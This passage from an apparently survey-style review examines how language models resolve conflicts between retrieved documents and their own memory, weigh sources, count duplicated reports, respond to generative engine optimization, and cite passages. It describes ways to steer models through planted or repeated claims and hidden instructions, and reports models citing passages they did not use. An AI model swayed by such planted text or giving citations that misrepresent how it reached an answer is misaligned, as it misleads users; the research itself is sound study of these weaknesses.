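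Jeripity Venkata acknowledges that he did not vary coherence. His models followed a bare sentence with no supporting detail almost every time, so coherence cannot be necessary. Internal contradictions may make a model less likely to follow a document, and their absence may be enough for the model to follow it. He also describes the gap between the two studies as 49 points, but he gets this figure by comparing opposite outcomes: models ignored the document 47 percent of the time in one study and followed it 96 percent of the time in the other. A model that ignores the document 47 percent of the time follows it at most 53 percent of the time, so the gap is at least 43 points.

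The situations are also harder to separate than the account requires. *ClashEval* supplied a single document and no earlier answer, yet the model's confidence still mattered. In the experiments of Fouilhé and colleagues described earlier, many models were also less likely to accept a single false statement when the country was familiar, and rewording the question changed the answers even though no wording named a source to trust. The three situations are a useful list of things to hold constant when comparing experiments, but they do not predict how a given model will respond to a given prompt.

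The high adoption rates are not evidence that models have become easier to mislead since 2024. Without a document, the five models answered only 40 to 62 percent of the questions correctly, so the false sentence often replaced an answer that was already wrong. Even on questions GPT-5.5 had answered correctly, it gave the false answer 98.2 percent of the time when the prompt only reminded it of its earlier answer. But these tests presented the false sentence as a user's plain assertion, with nothing to mark it as doubtful, whereas the earlier test used a retrieved passage that named Blob Lawnface.

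### Whether the answer mentions the conflict

All these measures record which answer the model chose. Someone reading the answer also needs to know that the passage and the model's memory conflicted, especially if the model chose wrongly. Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Choosing a Side Is Not Enough*, using 86 questions in health, psychology and economics chosen from 150 in an existing benchmark. Each of five models had answered every question correctly at least 80 percent of the time. The models were GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Qwen3.6-27B and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

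For each question, a language model wrote a document supporting a plausible wrong answer, without being told whether the answer was right. The researchers then had the document rewritten as a casual social-media post, an encyclopedia-style article and a formal paper. In one question, a young man with a stab wound to the chest needs the fluid around his heart drained, but the false documents recommend draining the space around the lungs. The researchers placed the document in a low-stakes request, such as expanding personal study notes, or a high-stakes one, such as updating an emergency department's protocol.

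Before these writing tasks, the models took a multiple-choice test that used the encyclopedia-style articles and some questions from two older benchmarks. They had to justify each answer in two to four sentences. Every prompt contained a conflict, but only about a third of the justifications flagged it. The models chose the false answer most of the time on every set except one, whose documents openly contradict common knowledge. They were misled most often by the psychology documents and flagged the fewest conflicts there. GPT-5.4 flagged conflicts much more often than the other four models, and GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 kept to their correct answers most often.

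Gemini, Qwen and DeepSeek mentioned the conflict substantially more often in their reasoning than in their justification. Many chat applications hide the reasoning, so their users would not see a conflict mentioned only there. Claude flagged conflicts more often in the justification than in the reasoning. In all five models, answers that flagged the conflict were much more likely to be right. This correlation may arise because clumsier falsehoods are easier both to notice and to reject. Gemini and Qwen sometimes pointed out the conflict but still chose the false answer.

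When a writing task included a bad document, Claude refused high-stakes requests more often than the other models did. GPT-5.4 usually wrote the text, and when it did, it corrected the false claim more often than any other model. Of the 74 refusals that the researchers read, only nine contained nothing but the refusal. The rest offered a corrected version, listed options or supplied the revised text.

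None of the five models Luo and colleagues tested consistently refused more and warned more as the stakes rose and as the document looked more credible, which they expected a careful model to do. Only Claude and GPT-5.4 wrote the requested text less often when the stakes were high, and the stakes made little difference to how often any model flagged the conflict. More formal documents made Claude refuse more and, across the models, made it harder to see which claims in the output came from the document.

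The models' warnings depended heavily on how plausible the false claim was, which the same five models had rated from 0 to 3. They flagged nearly all the least plausible claims but only about a quarter of the most plausible, which are also the hardest for users to catch themselves. This resembles the effect of blatant errors in *ClashEval*.

Another language model, Claude Opus 4.8, judged all the responses. The models occasionally flagged a conflict in documents written to support the right answer, so either some of those documents contained errors or the models raised false alarms. The requests included no system instructions, so the study does not show how much it would help if an operator asked a model to report contradictions.

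### The choice as a probability problem

Suppose a model remembers one answer and the passage gives another. As an illustration, let memory be right with probability q on questions of this kind and the passage with probability t. Assume that the two sources err independently and that exactly one of them is right. The passage is right and memory wrong with probability t(1 − q), and the reverse has probability (1 − t)q, so the odds in favour of the passage are

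t(1 − q) / ((1 − t)q)

The table uses t = 0.8 throughout. In the last column, both sources can now be wrong, but two wrong answers are assumed always to differ.

| q | Odds for the passage | Probability that the passage is right, if exactly one source is right | The same, if both may be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| 0.8 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| 0.6 | 2.67 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
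| 0.1 | 36.00 | 0.97 | 0.78 |

If a passage is right 80 percent of the time, the model should follow it over a memory that is right 60 percent of the time, but not over one that is right 90 percent of the time. In a conflict, the more reliable source is always more likely to be right, and any dependence between the sources' errors changes only the size of its advantage. When both sources draw on the same web pages, for example, they tend to be right together, which makes conflicts rarer. With t = 0.8 and q = 0.6, independent sources are both right 48 percent of the time. If they are instead both right 55 percent of the time, only the passage is right in 25 percent of cases and only the memory in 5 percent, so the probability that the passage is right in a conflict rises from 0.73 to 0.83.

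The two patterns in *ClashEval* roughly match this calculation. An absurd value is a reason to lower t, and a confident memory is a reason to raise q. But confidence is a poor substitute for q unless it matches how often the model is right. In *ClashEval*, Llama-3 gave its own answers an average probability of 0.73 but was right on only 23 percent of the questions. At t = 0.8, the passage's probability is 0.60 if q is set to 0.73 and 0.93 if q is set to 0.23.

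### Trust in the passage as an explicit setting

Pham and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, argue that a system needs to be told how reliable its passages are. They write the odds, here as logarithms, in two parts:

log [ P(passage right | E) / P(memory right | E) ] = log (ρ₁/ρ₂) + log [ P(E | passage right) / P(E | memory right) ]

E is the evidence about the question at hand, such as whether the model gives the same answer every time it is asked. ρ₁ is the share of all conflicts in which the passage is right, and ρ₂ is the share in which memory is right. Their ratio is the prior, an estimate made before looking at the particular case. If the sources err independently, this ratio equals the odds in the illustration above. The last term then adjusts the prior for E.

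A rule fixed in advance ignores the prior. Pham and Tran score a right answer as +1, a wrong one as −1 and an abstention as 0, so answering is worthwhile only if the answer is more likely right than wrong. If π is the share of contexts that are right, and the contexts differ in no other way from one deployment to another, a fixed rule scores

S(π) = πS(1) + (1 − π)S(0)

A rule's average score changes in a straight line with π, the share of contexts that are right, from its score when every context is wrong to its score when every context is right. Suppose, on a scale of 100, that following the text scores 70 with right contexts and −65 with wrong ones, while relying mainly on memory scores 40 and −10. The two lines cross at about π = 0.65. The operator should rely mainly on memory below that share and follow the text above it.

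Some methods instead adjust how much they rely on the context according to how much it disagrees with the model's memory. AdaCAD compares the model's probabilities for the next token with and without the context, then pushes the answer further in the direction the context moved it, with a stronger push when the difference is larger. Pham and Tran object that a large difference shows that the context and the model's memory disagree, but not which one is wrong. They tested this on GRACE, a set of questions whose context is a list of facts from the database Wikidata. Each question comes with the right facts, with a necessary fact missing, with a wrong fact in its place, or with the right and wrong facts together.

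In Llama-3.1-8B, when the context was wrong, the push was almost the same whether the model's memory was right (0.375) or wrong (0.367). On 267 questions that the model could answer alone but whose context was wrong, it answered incorrectly 19.9 percent of the time with a plain prompt and 69.7 percent of the time with AdaCAD. However, AdaCAD scored best of all the methods when the context was right.

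The proposed alternative collects evidence about memory separately. The model lists what it knows about the facts in the context, six times over, and a small trained network estimates how likely each item is to be true, partly from how many of the lists contain it. The model then answers from both sources, and a classifier gives each candidate answer a probability P. The classifier learned from data in which a quarter of the contexts were right. The operator supplies the expected share π, and the system adjusts the candidates that come from the context:

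logit P′ = logit P + logit π − logit 0.25

The logit is the logarithm of the odds. With π = 0.8, the adjustment multiplies the odds by 12, which raises a candidate answer's probability from 0.2 to 0.75. The system then gives that answer instead of abstaining.

On GRACE, the system scored 45.3 with a Qwen model and 35.0 with Llama, while the best alternatives scored 29.4 and 27.5. It also did better than every fixed rule across most mixtures of right and wrong contexts. In those comparisons, Pham and Tran gave the system the true share of right contexts, which an operator would have to estimate. They had also developed the system on the same benchmark.

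A test on *ClashEval*, with hypotheses recorded in advance, was less favourable. Only 11 percent of the documents were right, while the system was configured for 25 percent. With Llama, the system scored −29.1, about 11 points better than a plain prompt, but a method that ignored the documents and often abstained scored −9.5. The classifier gave an average probability of 0.49 to answers that were right 18 percent of the time. This result does not refute the argument for an explicit prior, which follows from the rules of probability. But the adjustment needs accurate starting probabilities, and their accuracy did not carry over from lists of facts to ordinary passages.

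### When following the text is the better rule

Operators usually add retrieval because the model's memory lacks information they need. GPT-4o answered 8.8 percent of *ClashEval*'s news questions correctly on its own and 97.1 percent with the right article. For private documents such as a company's contracts, q is close to zero, so even a mediocre document is a better source than the model's memory.

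Pham and Tran found that weighing the sources did not help when the model's memory was poor. On housing law questions, which the Qwen model got wrong 60 percent of the time by itself, their system scored 2.0 and a plain prompt scored 11.4. Setting π to 0.99 raised the system's score to 8.8, still below the plain prompt.

Updates are harder, because the model may be confident about a fact that used to be true. Fouilhé and colleagues give the example of the men's football world champions, who were Argentina from 2022 until Spain beat them in the 2026 final. Older training text may repeat the earlier result thousands of times, which makes the model confident in an outdated answer. The same is true of Boluarte's presidency. Any method that treats confidence as reliability will favor the old answer over the correction that retrieval is meant to supply, unless it also accounts for how quickly such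 facts change. *Three Regimes* offers little guidance here, since most of its questions concern facts that stay the same, such as who directed a film.

Longpre and colleagues recommended training models to prefer retrieved text over memory. When they added passages with substituted answers to the training data, their model almost stopped answering from memory, and its F1 score on an unfamiliar set of questions rose by 4 to 7 percent. A model trained this way will also repeat planted falsehoods. That may be acceptable for a collection that the operator checks and keeps current, because a wrong answer then usually comes from a document that someone can correct. Preferring the text is much riskier when the model looks up settled facts on the open web, because its memory of them is often good and the operator doesn't control the pages.

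## When retrieved documents disagree with each other

A rule that retrieved text outranks memory does not help when the retrieved passages contradict each other. A search for the start of Fujimori's term might return one report that gives July 28, 2026, another that gives July 27, and an old page that still names Boluarte as president. A model can follow any of the three and cite a passage for its answer, and a reader who sees only the answer won't know about the inter-context conflict. In *Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs* (2026), models read texts of about 1,000 words that contained two conflicting facts. For almost every question, they gave one answer without mentioning the other. The prompt asked for a name only, but the models still didn't mention most contradictions when the researchers dropped that restriction.

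### Why sources disagree

The right response depends on why the documents disagree. *DRAGged into Conflicts* (Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025), a study from Google Research and Bar-Ilan University, distinguishes five cases. The last column gives the number of questions of each type in the study's benchmark, CONFLICTS.

| Relation between the sources | Example | Suitable response | Questions |
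|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict | When the Titanic set sail | Answer directly | 161 |
| Complementary information | Which airport is the biggest | Combine the partial answers | 115 |
| Conflicting opinions or research | Whether fasting helps people with diabetes | Describe the debate neutrally | 115 |
| Outdated information | How many countries recognise same-sex marriage | Give the latest figure | 62 |
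| Misinformation | When a television season first aired | Ignore the inaccurate source | 5 |

Complementary answers seem to contradict each other, but both can be true. If one airport covers the most land and another handles the most passengers, two documents can name different airports as the largest, and a reader can accept both answers.

The 458 questions, which have an average of 9.2 search results each, come from older datasets whose questions tend to produce conflicting results, so they don't show how often results conflict in ordinary searches. Cattan and colleagues think misinformation was rare because search engines rank unreliable pages lower. The five cases of misinformation are too few to show how well models handle it.

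With an ordinary prompt, the tested models gave suitable responses to between 59.4 and 68.3 percent of the questions. On questions with a single right answer, their responses contained that answer about 90 percent of the time, so many of the unsuitable responses had the right answer but presented it badly. One response, for example, presented an old count of visitors to the International Space Station as an alternative to the current one. Telling the models the correct type of conflict raised the share of suitable responses by 24 percentage points on average, while asking them to identify the type before answering raised it by 9. The best model identified the type correctly 65.3 percent of the time.

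The gains differed greatly between types. These are the percentages of suitable responses from Gemini 2.5 Flash when it reasoned before answering:

| Type | Ordinary prompt | Model identifies the type first | Model receives the correct type |
|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict | 78.4 | 74.7 | 90.1 |
| Complementary information | 83.3 | 83.3 | 94.7 |
| Outdated information or misinformation | 74.2 | 75.8 | 80.3 |
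| Conflicting opinions or research | 36.2 | 73.3 | 87.9 |

On contested questions, the model often gave only one view or heavily favoured one, and reminding it that the sources disagreed corrected most of this. The reminder helped much less when sources were outdated or false, probably because the model still had to decide which source was current or correct. Gemini 2.5 Flash also graded the responses, and its grades matched human judgements on 89 percent of a sample of 100.

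### Relevance and style

Early work on which passage wins looked at the text alone. Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, collected real web passages on contentious yes-or-no questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. They gave a model one passage for each side, in both orders, and calculated each passage's win rate:

win rate = comparisons in which the model gives the passage's answer / all its comparisons

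A passage paired with six opposing passages in both orders has 12 comparisons. If the model's answer agrees with it in nine of them, its win rate is 0.75.

In four of the five models, all except GPT-4, passages won more often when their embeddings were closer to the question's. Wan and colleagues then had another model edit the passages. Adding scientific references, adding information or making the tone more objective had little effect or lowered the win rate. Adding an opening line stating that the text was about the question raised the win rate substantially. As a control, they added a closing line thanking the reader.

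The edits are good evidence that relevance to the question caused some of the wins, at least in models of that period. They are weaker evidence that models ignore credibility, because the models had little besides the wording to judge it by. The passages came without web addresses or publication dates, and the prompt limited the models to the supplied text.

### Who is speaking

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, added the missing source labels. They gave 13 open models two tables about an invented person, place or product that differed in one detail, such as a date of birth. They measured how far a label moved the model's choice:

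source preference = P(A | tables with source labels) − P(A | tables without labels)

If naming a government registry as the source of one table raises the probability of that table's answer, A, from 0.50 to 0.60, the preference is 10 percentage points. The sources were also invented, so the models could not rely on what they had learned about a particular newspaper. Across the models, government agencies ranked first, newspapers second, and private individuals and social-media users last. Newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers also had an advantage.

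Models are much worse at telling a reliable news outlet from an unreliable one. In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models, including GPT-5, questions with numerical answers, then told each model that a named outlet had given a certain figure and asked again. The 132 outlets were real and varied in popularity and reliability, as measured by a composite of published ratings. When two outlets gave the same figure for the same question, the more reliable one changed the answer more in 51 to 52 percent of pairs, compared with 50 percent expected by chance. The size of the change barely correlated with an outlet's popularity (0.07) or reliability (0.03). Larger and newer models were better at resisting false figures but no better at weighing outlets by reliability.

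Part of the problem is that models do not fully use the information they have about outlets. When prompted to rate an outlet before answering, they gave ratings that correlated at 0.41 with the published ones, and the changes in their answers correlated at only 0.46 with their own ratings. These trials set one claim against the model's memory, whereas Schuster and colleagues set two passages against each other. The results are still compatible, since a label is enough to distinguish a registry from a username but does not show how two newspapers differ.

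The source's name can also outweigh the content when the documents don't contradict each other. *Source Preference in the Wild* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash, on web searches for products, hotels and scholarly papers. It compared results from different sites that met the same requirements, and rotated each list so that every result appeared in every position. Every model favoured some sites and avoided others. For example, ten of the 12 favoured Booking.com, while half avoided Expedia.

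Song and colleagues then looked at pairs in which one result met one requirement fewer than the other. When the worse result came from a favoured site and the better one from an avoided site, agents that chose exactly one of the two chose the worse result a median of 68 percent of the time. With the sites reversed, the figure was 2 percent, and with two neutral sites it was 19 percent. Hiding the sites' names weakened the preferences, and putting a favoured site's name on the same item made agents choose it more often, so the name itself affects the choice. A prompt that warned against preconceptions about sites reduced the effect, although *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) finds that simple prompts are often not enough.

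### Order, date and memory

Researchers usually present passages in every order because position alone can change the answer. In the tests by Schuster and colleagues, models more sensitive to position tended to be less sensitive to the source, with a correlation of −0.4. An application that shows its passages in a single order gives one of them an advantage unrelated to its content.

When documents disagree because a fact has changed, their dates should determine which one a model follows. The CONFLICTS benchmark gave models the publication date of each search result where one was available, but Gemini 2.5 Flash still responded inappropriately to about a quarter of the questions about outdated or false information. The benchmark did not test the same passage with different dates, so it does not show how much dates influence a model's response.

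The model's memory can also affect which document it follows. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that a model adopts a wrong answer from an outside source more often when it already considered that answer plausible. This could make it more likely to accept an old page that names Boluarte as president.

### Why counting passages misleads

Suppose a news agency wrongly reports that Fujimori took office on July 27, and four newspapers reprint the story. Two other reporters attend the ceremony and each write that it took place on July 28. A search returns all seven articles. Assume that one of the two dates is right, that both are equally likely before reading the articles, and that any independent report is right 80 percent of the time. Each independent report then multiplies the odds of its date by 0.8/0.2, or 4.

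| What is counted | Reports of July 27 | Reports of July 28 | Odds for July 27 | Probability of July 27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Articles | 5 | 2 | 4³ = 64 | 0.98 |
| Original reports | 1 | 2 | 4⁻¹ = 0.25 | 0.20 |

The four reprints contain no new information about the date, but counting them makes the wrong answer look almost certain.

Copies are common in real news. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) searched 200,000 English articles from 2017 to 2019 and matched 18.9 percent of them with a near-copy from another outlet. The true share is probably higher, because many copies lay outside the sample. Most of the pairs they examined were agency stories, articles shared between newspapers with the same owner, or syndicated content. Their program recognised 92 percent of reprints trimmed as an editor might trim them, but none of the 600 versions that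 language models had reworded.

Metales and colleagues tested how models treat copies by showing four models 80 false claims about invented people. Each claim appeared in one or more news reports from invented outlets. The table gives the share of claims that the models accepted as true.

| Model | One report | Three identical reports | Three identical reports and a note that they share one source | Three differently worded reports |
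|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.06 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.34 |
| phi4 14B | 0.21 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

Identical copies greatly raised acceptance in the two small models, and the note made no significant difference to them. Acceptance also rose in the Gemini models, but not significantly, partly because Gemini 2.5 Flash already accepted claims from a single report. Gemini 2.5 Pro responded strongly to the note, perhaps too strongly, since a single source is still weak evidence for a claim. The models accepted true and false claims about invented people at nearly the same rates, so the note led Gemini 2.5 Pro to reject true claims as well. When it could also answer that it was unsure, it did so for every claim with the note.

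Repetition can also overturn a preference for official sources. Schuster and colleagues gave models a government table and a conflicting one from social media, then repeated the social media table. Attributing the copies to two different users moved the models' preference by an average of 33.9 points, and attributing both to the same user moved it by 30.0. Naming two users above a single table moved it by only 6.2. Repeating the text mattered much more than the number of users it was attributed to. Telling the models to disregard repetition helped but usually did not restore the original preference.

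By contrast, Metales and colleagues found that Llama 3.2 accepted none of the false claims when all three copies came from one outlet. The tasks may explain the difference, since Metales and colleagues had models judge a single claim, while Schuster and colleagues had them choose between two.

Rewording one document can change a model's answer more often than adding distinct documents. In *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026), every document opposed the model's original answer. DeepSeek-R1-8B changed its answer in 76.5 percent of cases when the documents were paraphrases of one another, and in 67.6 percent when they were distinct. With only one or two documents, distinct ones changed the answer more often. However, *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness* (2026) reports an experiment in which duplicating a retrieved item word for word left overall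 correctness unchanged.

A better method is to count the separate origins of each claim. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) has a grader trace every cited source to its "evidence root", such as an interview, a measurement or a press release. The sources count as independent support only if they have at least two roots. In the example, the five articles that give July 27 share one root, and the other two have two between them.

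### Which sites AI search relies on

A search system determines which sources can disagree, and AI search often returns different sites from ordinary search. *Navigating the Shift* (2026) found little overlap between the sites that AI systems cited and those in Google's top ten results. Such studies often measure overlap with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of sites on both lists by the number on at least one. Two lists of ten with three sites in common have an index of 3/17, or 0.18. *User First Intelligence* (2026) cites an audit by Grossman and colleagues of 11,500 queries, in which the average index for Google Search, Gemini and AI Overviews (the summaries that Google shows with its results) was below 0.2.

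A low index can make the difference look larger than it is. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) found that, for medical questions, AI Overviews cited 44.4 percent of the pages in the traditional top five, but the index was only 0.20 because AI Overviews cited many more pages in total. *User First Intelligence* cites another audit, of 55,393 queries, in which about 70 percent of the domains in AI Overviews were also on the first page of results.

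AI search and ordinary search also draw on different kinds of site. In *Characterizing Web Search in The Age of Generative AI* (2025), OpenAI's GPT models relied heavily on encyclopedias and news media, while social media and forums made up as much as 35 percent of ordinary search results. *Generative Engine Optimization* (2025) found a similar pattern in product searches. In one US comparison, 92.1 percent of AI search's sources were third-party sites such as reviewers and publishers, while 32.9 percent of Google's results came from the brands themselves and 15.4 percent from social media.

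A system can cite fewer forum posts without citing better sources. On the medical questions, ordinary search cited academic and government health services more often, while AI Overviews cited more commercial health publishers. Source quality also varies by system. In *Verified Misguidance* (2026), the share of citations that failed a test of source suitability ranged from 8.0 percent for GPT-5 to 33.5 percent for Gemini 3 Flash. *WildSEEK* (2026) likewise found that GPT-5.4 retrieved the highest share of highly credible sources and Gemini 3.1 the lowest.

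Some companies' systems favour their own sites. *Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search* (2026) compared the two companies' AI overviews for queries in Chinese. Baidu's most-cited host accounted for 27.1 percent of its references, against 6.6 percent for Google's, and several of Baidu's leading hosts were its own. The two systems' answers scored as fairly similar in meaning despite the different sources, but two texts on the same subject can score high even when they disagree on a detail.

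There is less evidence on whether these systems favour machine-written text. Schuster and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Tan and colleagues, which found that models prefer text written by a language model when passages conflict. That result concerns passages already in the prompt, so it does not show that AI search retrieves or cites machine-written pages more often. Wan and colleagues' experiments are evidence against a general preference, because a language model made the edits and most of its stylistic rewrites did not help.

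### Generative engine optimization

Generative engine optimization (GEO) means writing or editing web pages so that AI systems cite them or give them more space in an answer. Aggarwal, Murahari and colleagues introduced the term in 2023. According to *Query Implied Generative Engine Optimization* (2026), they proposed several ways to measure how visible a page is in an answer and found that adding citations, statistics and authoritative references made pages more visible.

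This result and the finding that references did not make the model more likely to agree with a passage can both be true, because the studies measured different things. Wan and colleagues recorded which side of a question the model took, while GEO studies measure how much of a page appears in the answer. An answer can quote a page at length and still reach the opposite conclusion.

Marketers often quote a 40 percent gain from the 2023 paper. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey of the field, rejects this as a general claim because it was the largest relative gain on one measure in one set-up. A 40 percent relative gain would raise a page's share of an answer from 10 percent to 14 percent. The survey accepts that presentation can change how much of an answer a retrieved page receives. It also reports that general writing rules transfer poorly, that a passage's position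 and relevance often matter more, and that competition can reduce the gains.

Most of these experiments also use a fixed set of documents, so the edited page is always in the prompt. On the web, the system has to retrieve the page first, and according to the survey, edits meant to increase a page's share of the answer can make it harder to retrieve. The survey gives a low rating to the evidence that honest GEO lastingly improves a page's chances of being found across several systems. *Do GEO Gains Survive the Live Web?* (2026) includes the retrieval step by publishing edited pages for 80 invented brands and recording how AI search systems rank them. Even then, a single search is a poor measure, because answers vary between runs, wordings and dates, as Schulte, Bleeker and Kaufmann (2026) point out in *Don't Measure Once*.

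Much GEO is ordinary good editing. A newspaper that puts the inauguration date in its first sentence, names its source and marks an old article as outdated helps human readers as much as models. *What Generative Search Engines Like and How to Optimize Web Content Cooperatively* (2025) tests for this by measuring both the quality of the whole answer and the visibility of the edited page. Its method made rarely cited documents more visible without making the answers worse.

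Editing becomes manipulation when it gains influence by misleading the reader or the model. Inventing statistics does this, as does publishing one claim under several names so that it looks independently confirmed. The survey's checklist for GEO studies includes verified sources, disclosure and no hidden instructions. Some cases are harder to classify, such as the opening line that Wan and colleagues added to their passages, which was true and visible but gave the model no new reason to believe what followed.

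## Whether answers and citations match the retrieved text

A page cited in an AI answer may have had no effect on that answer, and it may not support the sentence next to the citation. A model given retrieved passages can still write something that none of them contains, misread a passage or cite the wrong one, and the finished answer looks much the same in each case.

### Four kinds of mismatch

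Suppose a system retrieves three passages for a short profile of Peru's new president. Passage 1, a news report from July 28, 2026, states that Keiko Fujimori won the June runoff and took office that day. Passage 2, from February, states that José María Balcázar replaced José Jerí. Passage 3 is a visitor's guide that describes Lima as Peru's capital. The model writes four sentences, each with a different fault.

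| Sentence | Citation | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| Fujimori's term lasts five years. | None | No passage gives the length of her term |
| She replaced José Jerí. | Passage 2 | The model misread the passage, in which Balcázar replaced Jerí |
| She won the runoff in June. | Passage 3 | Passage 1 supports this claim, but Passage 3 does not |
| The country's capital is Lima. | Passage 3 | The passage supports the claim, but the model did not use it |

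The sentence about the five-year term is true but unfaithful, because the model supplied it from memory. Anyone who has the three passages can find the faults in the first three rows, but not the one in the last row, because the sentence and citation would look the same if the model had taken the fact from the guide. This last fault still matters to an operator, who might correct an error in a cited document and find that the answer does not change.

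### Citation precision and recall

Two measures summarise how well citations support an answer. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, describe precision as the average correctness of the citations and recall as the proportion of statements with accurate citations. If each sentence counts as one statement:

citation precision = citations that support their sentence / all citations

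citation recall = sentences with a supporting citation / all sentences

Only one of the profile's three citations, the one for Lima, supports its sentence, so precision is 0.33. One of the four sentences has a supporting citation, so recall is 0.25. Citing Passage 1 for the runoff would raise precision to 0.67 and recall to 0.50. Deleting the two wrong citations would instead raise precision to 1 and leave recall at 0.25, so a system that rarely cites anything can still have high precision.

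Researchers usually use a classifier trained to decide whether one text implies another to judge whether a source supports a statement. Even a perfect classifier would miss some problems. In one example from Wallat and colleagues, a user asks how long Gabby is in a coma in *The Choice*. The answer attaches five citations to the words "novel" and "the choice", all of which could count as correct, but none to "three months", the only fact the user wanted.

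Neither measure tests whether the source is right, so an answer that accurately cites an outdated page can score 1 on both. The citation for Lima also counts as a success, although the model did not use the passage.

### Testing whether a passage was used

To find out whether a passage influenced an answer, researchers can remove it and measure how much less probable the same answer becomes. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, use this measure:

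drop = log p(R | C, x) − log p(R | C without the removed text, x)

R is the answer, C the text in the context and x the question. The method tests a single sentence of the answer by calculating its probability given the sentences before it. If removing Passage 1 cuts the probability of the sentence about the runoff from 0.8 to 0.1, its log probability drops by log 8, or about 2.1. If removing the guide cuts the probability of the sentence about Lima from 0.96 to 0.95, its log probability drops by only 0.01.

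Removing pieces one at a time requires a separate run for each piece. ContextCite, the method that Cohen-Wang and colleagues propose, needs fewer runs:

1. It splits the context into d pieces, usually sentences.
2. It makes 32 versions of the context, keeping or removing each sentence at random with equal probability.
3. It calculates the probability p of the original answer with each version.
4. It fits a contribution w for each sentence:

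log( p / (1 − p) ) ≈ b + w₁v₁ + … + w_d v_d

Here vᵢ is 1 if sentence i is present and 0 if not, and b is a constant. The fitting procedure sets most contributions to zero, which works because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. In one example, 32 runs were enough for a context of 98 sentences.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on two small open models, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, with up to 1,000 examples from each of three question-answering and summarization datasets. They removed the sentences that each method ranked highest and measured how much the probability of the original answer dropped. ContextCite matched or beat the alternatives, including rankings by attention weight and by similarity to the answer. Ranking by attention weight did nearly as well as ContextCite on Llama but did poorly on Phi.

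A removal test shows that the passage made the sentence more probable, not that it supports the sentence. A misread passage can have a large contribution, so checking a citation requires both tests:

| | Removing the passage makes the sentence much less probable | Removing it changes little |
|---|---|---|
| Passage supports the sentence | The model used the passage correctly | The model probably did not need the passage, as with Lima |
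| Passage does not support the sentence | The model misread the passage, as with Jerí | The citation is wrong, as with the runoff |

Repeated information makes the right-hand column less reliable. Suppose the context contains a news report and a reprint of it, and the answer has a probability of 0.73 if at least one is present and 0.05 if neither is. Removing either one changes nothing, so a test that removes one document at a time would wrongly suggest that the model used neither. Random removal does better, because some versions lack both. An ordinary least-squares fit to the four combinations gives each report a contribution of 2, but the fitted formula is inaccurate:

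| Documents present | Actual probability | Probability from the fitted formula |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| Either one alone | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| Neither | 0.05 | 0.12 |

Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect the formula to fail in this way when many sources contain the same information. They suggest holding back a few runs to check its predictions.

They describe other limits too. If an answer reads "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old", the age follows from the first sentence, so the test may not trace it to any source. Removing a sentence can also change who a later "he" refers to. The 32 runs take 32 times as much computation as generating the answer, although they can run in parallel and the same runs cover every statement in the answer.

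### Correct citations and faithful ones

Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful only if the cited document was in the context, supports the statement and causally affected what the model wrote. This "citation faithfulness" is stricter than the faithfulness discussed so far. They call it post-rationalization when a model answers from memory and then looks for a document to cite. Some systems are designed to do something similar, writing the answer first and then searching for supporting sources.

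Their experiment used Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained for retrieval-augmented generation. The model answered questions from Google users, using five passages for each question. The researchers then took a short cited phrase from an answer, such as "Emperor penguin", added it to the end of another passage without any supporting facts, and asked the question again. If the model cited the altered passage for that phrase, it had probably matched words without checking for support.

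The model did this in 12 percent of 936 cases when the altered passage was a random one. The rate was 57 percent for passages the model had judged relevant but not cited, and 55 percent for passages it had cited for something else.

The experiment doesn't establish the claim in the paper's summary that up to 57 percent of citations lack faithfulness. The figure is the rate at which one model cited passages altered to attract a citation, and the rate for ordinary citations could be much lower. The test also reveals little about where the answer came from. Command R+ could have taken the fact from the original passage and then cited the altered one by mistake. Wallat and colleagues acknowledge that their test is preliminary and that other models need testing. The result is still good evidence that a citation can be a poor record of how a model reached its answer.

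### Sufficient context and abstention

Some unsupported answers arise because the search returned too little information. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) call a context sufficient if it contains enough information for a plausible answer to the question. The answer need not be true, so an outdated page can be sufficient. Two contradictory pages are insufficient unless something, such as a date, helps to choose between them. Applying this definition does not require knowing the right answer, so a system can use it while running. Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly judged whether the context was sufficient in 93 percent of 115 hand-labelled examples.

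Ideally, a model answers when it can do so correctly and abstains otherwise. The next table gives percentages for the same 115 questions, 52 of which had insufficient context.

| Model | Insufficient: right | Insufficient: abstained | Insufficient: wrong | Sufficient: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 9.6 | 50.0 | 40.4 | 14.3 |
| GPT-4o | 23.1 | 61.5 | 15.4 | 12.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.6 | 53.8 | 36.5 | 3.2 |
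| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 7.7 | 73.1 | 19.2 | 17.5 |
| Gemma 27B | 9.6 | 55.8 | 34.6 | 25.4 |

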